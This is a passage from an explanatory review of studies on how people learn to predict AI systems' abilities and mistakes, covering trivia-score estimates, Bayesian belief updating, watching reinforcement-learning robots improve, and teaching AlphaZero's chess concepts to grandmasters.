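People may have the same difficulty, but the agent is only a rough model of them. The agent lost to a program that copied its opponent's last move, though students found that program easy to beat. The agent's learning curves correlated with the students' at 0.38, while the curves of two halves of the student group correlated with each other at 0.81.

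Brockbank and Vul also reversed the roles and had programs predict 192 other students. Each program counted how often the student showed certain habits, such as repeating a move, and played whatever would beat the student's most likely choice. The two programs that kept only three counts lost to most students. The three that kept 27 counts won on average, and the one that tracked the student's last two moves beat 16 of 20 students. Simple counting therefore detected habits in people's play that were at least as complex as the rules people failed to find in a program's play.

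### Expecting one general ability

Someone who uses an AI system for several kinds of task has to learn how good it is at each. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI system. Two thirds of the participants then saw both actual scores.

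The AI's scores came from more than one real language model. The researchers picked a model for each topic so that its score would be close to the human players' scores. The "AI" was therefore a composite with much the same strengths and weaknesses as a person.

Participants who received no feedback rated the AI 3.0 points above themselves on average, and another person only 0.8 points above. Those who received feedback adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets (48 to 72 questions) and slowly after that, but never reached the true scores. By the end, they still rated an accurate AI about 0.6 points higher than an equally accurate person. The AI models in the study were much weaker than current ones, so high expectations of an AI at trivia would be more accurate today.

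Participants also expected the AI's abilities in the four topics to correlate much more strongly than a person's, although the actual correlations were similar for both. When a weak AI scored lower than they had expected, they lowered their estimates for every topic, including mathematics and video games, where their first estimates had already been too low. They learned some differences between topics, but after 16 sets their estimates for each topic were still too close to the AI's overall average.

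Some of this caution is sensible. Before the last set on a topic, a participant had seen only three scores for it, covering 36 questions. If the AI gets half the questions right, the average of three scores has a standard error of 1 point. With so little data, an observer should pull the estimate for each topic towards the overall average. But the same reasoning applies to a human player, so it doesn't explain why participants did so more for the AI.

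One result fits poorly with the idea that people expect tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for AI. Without feedback, participants who thought they had done badly on a set expected another person to do worse on it too, but hardly lowered their estimate for the AI.

### Revising too little

People can also learn slowly because they change their minds too little after each answer. Suppose a user thinks an AI is right 70% of the time, and is as sure of this as if they had seen it get seven answers right and three wrong. The AI then makes a mistake. By Bayes' rule, the user should lower the estimate to 64%, which is seven right answers out of 11. A user who revises too little might lower it only to 67%, and one who doesn't revise stays at 70%. A user who thinks the AI is now due a right answer might raise the estimate to 75%, which is a change in the wrong direction.

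In this example, Bayes' rule changes the user's estimate b after answer number t by

(y − b) / (10 + t),

where y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. If the AI is really right only 30% of the time, the estimates will on average develop like this:

| Answers seen | User who follows Bayes' rule | User who always moves half as far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 50% | 58% |
| 90 | 34% | 43% |
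| 1,000 | 30% | 34% |

The user who follows Bayes' rule is within 4 points of the truth after 90 answers, while the conservative user, who moves half as far at each step, needs about 1,000. The conservative user needs far more than twice as many answers because the steps shrink as answers accumulate, so the later steps are too small to make up quickly for moving too little early on.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured how much people's predictions of an AI change with experience. Their 240 participants worked through ten grammar questions, ten travel-planning problems and ten questions about pictures, in varying order. For each one, they chose whether to answer themselves or let an AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right.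 The researchers had scripted the simulated AI's answers so that it got exactly three grammar questions, six travel problems and nine picture questions right.

Before each task, participants also said how they would change their estimate after one right or one wrong answer. The researchers used this to work out how firm each person's prior was. On average, people then changed their estimates about half as much as Bayes' rule implied given their priors. Many of the hypothetical answers were inconsistent, and the strictest analysis used fewer than half of the 7,200 trials, but looser criteria gave almost the same result.

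Participants also carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. If their estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task, they started the next about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as a mistake because the tasks were unrelated. But some carry-over is reasonable, since real language models do seem to have some general ability, and participants couldn't know that the researchers had set the AI's accuracy on each task by hand.

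These estimates affected whether participants let the AI answer. When a participant's estimate was 10 points higher, the odds that they would do so were a little under 20% higher. A user who is slow to revise their estimate will therefore tend to be slow to stop relying on a weak system or to start relying on a good one.

#### People who don't move at all

The average of about half a step misrepresents what individuals did. In a second analysis of the same data, *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), the three researchers found that 67.3% of the estimates didn't change after feedback. Those that did change moved, on average, about 95% as far as Bayes' rule implied. Most of the apparent conservatism thus came from people leaving their estimates unchanged rather than moving them too little.

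A person may have learned something even if their estimate didn't change. Someone whose prior carries as much weight as 100 earlier answers should lower their estimate from 70% to only 69.3% after the machine makes a mistake, and may not bother to report the change. The 95% figure probably makes people look better than they are, because it leaves out changes too small to report. It also doesn't show how often people revised in the wrong direction, because overly large revisions could offset those errors in the average.

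People were more likely to change their estimate when the AI's result surprised them, and slightly more likely after a mistake than after a right answer. Knowledge of AI, enjoyment of thinking and confidence in their own answers did not clearly predict who never changed their estimate during a task.

Some participants never changed their estimate of the AI's accuracy within any of the three tasks, so their average error stayed at 29.5 points. The other participants started each task with an average error of 30.5 points and finished with 21.1. Ten answers with full feedback therefore reduced their error by about a third, though counting the correct answers would have eliminated it.

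### Watching an agent that is still learning

Revising predictions slowly does more harm if the agent changes. Suppose a robot succeeded on 30% of its first 50 attempts and 90% of its latest 10. An observer who gives every attempt equal weight would estimate its success rate at 40%. To do better, the observer has to notice that the robot is learning and give more weight to its recent attempts.

Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, studied what people notice about such agents. They first interviewed nine people who watched a program learn to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. They then showed 34 others videos of two simulated robots, both real reinforcement-learning agents. One was learning to clean a room without breaking the furniture, and the other was learning to push a box of medicine across a table. Participants saw an early, a middle and a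 late clip of each robot and estimated after each clip how much of the task the robot had learned.

Participants' estimates rose from clip to clip, as the robots' actual scores did. Participants also judged correctly that the cleaning robot learned faster at first and that the other robot overtook it later. By the last clip, they had almost stopped saying that a robot lacked knowledge. They explained the behaviour in terms of what the robot wanted and knew and how it made decisions and learned, and they often credited it with careful planning. One interviewee thought the program wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward function did not include safety.

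The videos lasted under five minutes in total, so people can apparently see quite quickly that an agent is improving. But the test was easy because participants knew that the robots were learning, knew what earned them rewards, and saw the clips in order. Hilpert and colleagues also didn't ask participants to predict what a robot would do next.

### What speeds up learning

Cross and colleagues tested several ways to improve their language-model agent's play in rock-paper-scissors. Having the agent keep more than one guess at a time made almost no difference. Making its guesses more varied didn't help against the programs it already struggled with, and made it play worse against the five it had been beating.

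A hint about what to watch for worked much better. The researchers explained the three ways a player can change moves and told the agent to check whether its opponent's choice depended on the last result. Its win rates against the two programs that followed such rules rose from a little above chance to 67% and 72%. With an example of a different rule of the same kind instead of the hint, its win rates were 47% and 58%. Each condition had only three runs, and the researchers have not tested the hints on people. If people respond in the same way, telling users that an AI's mistakes depend on whether a page is scanned may help them more than showing them another hundred answers.

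Well-chosen examples can help people too. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues cite earlier research in which people predicted an AI's individual decisions better after seeing counterfactual examples, which show how a change to the input would change the AI's decision. A small change to the input can show which of two explanations is right, as a wall across an agent's usual route can. The order of examples also matters. In another study they cite, people who had a good first impression of an AI later predicted its performance more accurately than people who had a bad one. They also describe research which found that people's understanding of an AI got worse as the conditions in which it failed became more complex or more random, much as the students did worse against programs with more complex rules.

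The evidence for explanations is weaker. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas and colleagues cite studies in which explanations and displays of an AI's confidence didn't consistently help people decide when to rely on it. They also cite one in which seeing outcomes affected trust more than being able to interpret the model did. But trust and reliance are different from prediction, since an explanation could help someone foresee a mistake without making them trust the system more. To test this, researchers would have to take the explanations away and ask people to predict the system's answers to new questions.

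Biswas and colleagues also suggest showing users a running summary of the AI's results and prompting them to reflect on it, though they haven't tested either idea. In their experiment, a running count would have given participants the AI's accuracy on each task. A structured review of failures could do more by sorting results by the conditions in which they occurred. If the students playing rock-paper-scissors had seen their opponent's moves sorted by the result of the previous round, many would probably have spotted the rules that depended on that result. Such sorting helps only if the review's designer already suspects which conditions matter.

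In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach people what AlphaZero had learned about chess by playing against itself. They extracted concepts from the program that may go beyond what human players know, then showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts. All four got better at solving such positions. This is close to a test of prediction, because a player who understands one of AlphaZero's concepts should be better at finding the move the program would choose.

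Four people are too few to show how large the benefit is, and some of it could come from practice with unusual positions. The positions were also chosen to illustrate particular concepts, so the improvement may not carry over to predicting AlphaZero's moves in ordinary games. Most people who supervise an AI system know far less about its task than these grandmasters know about chess, so they may need much more teaching to learn anything similar.
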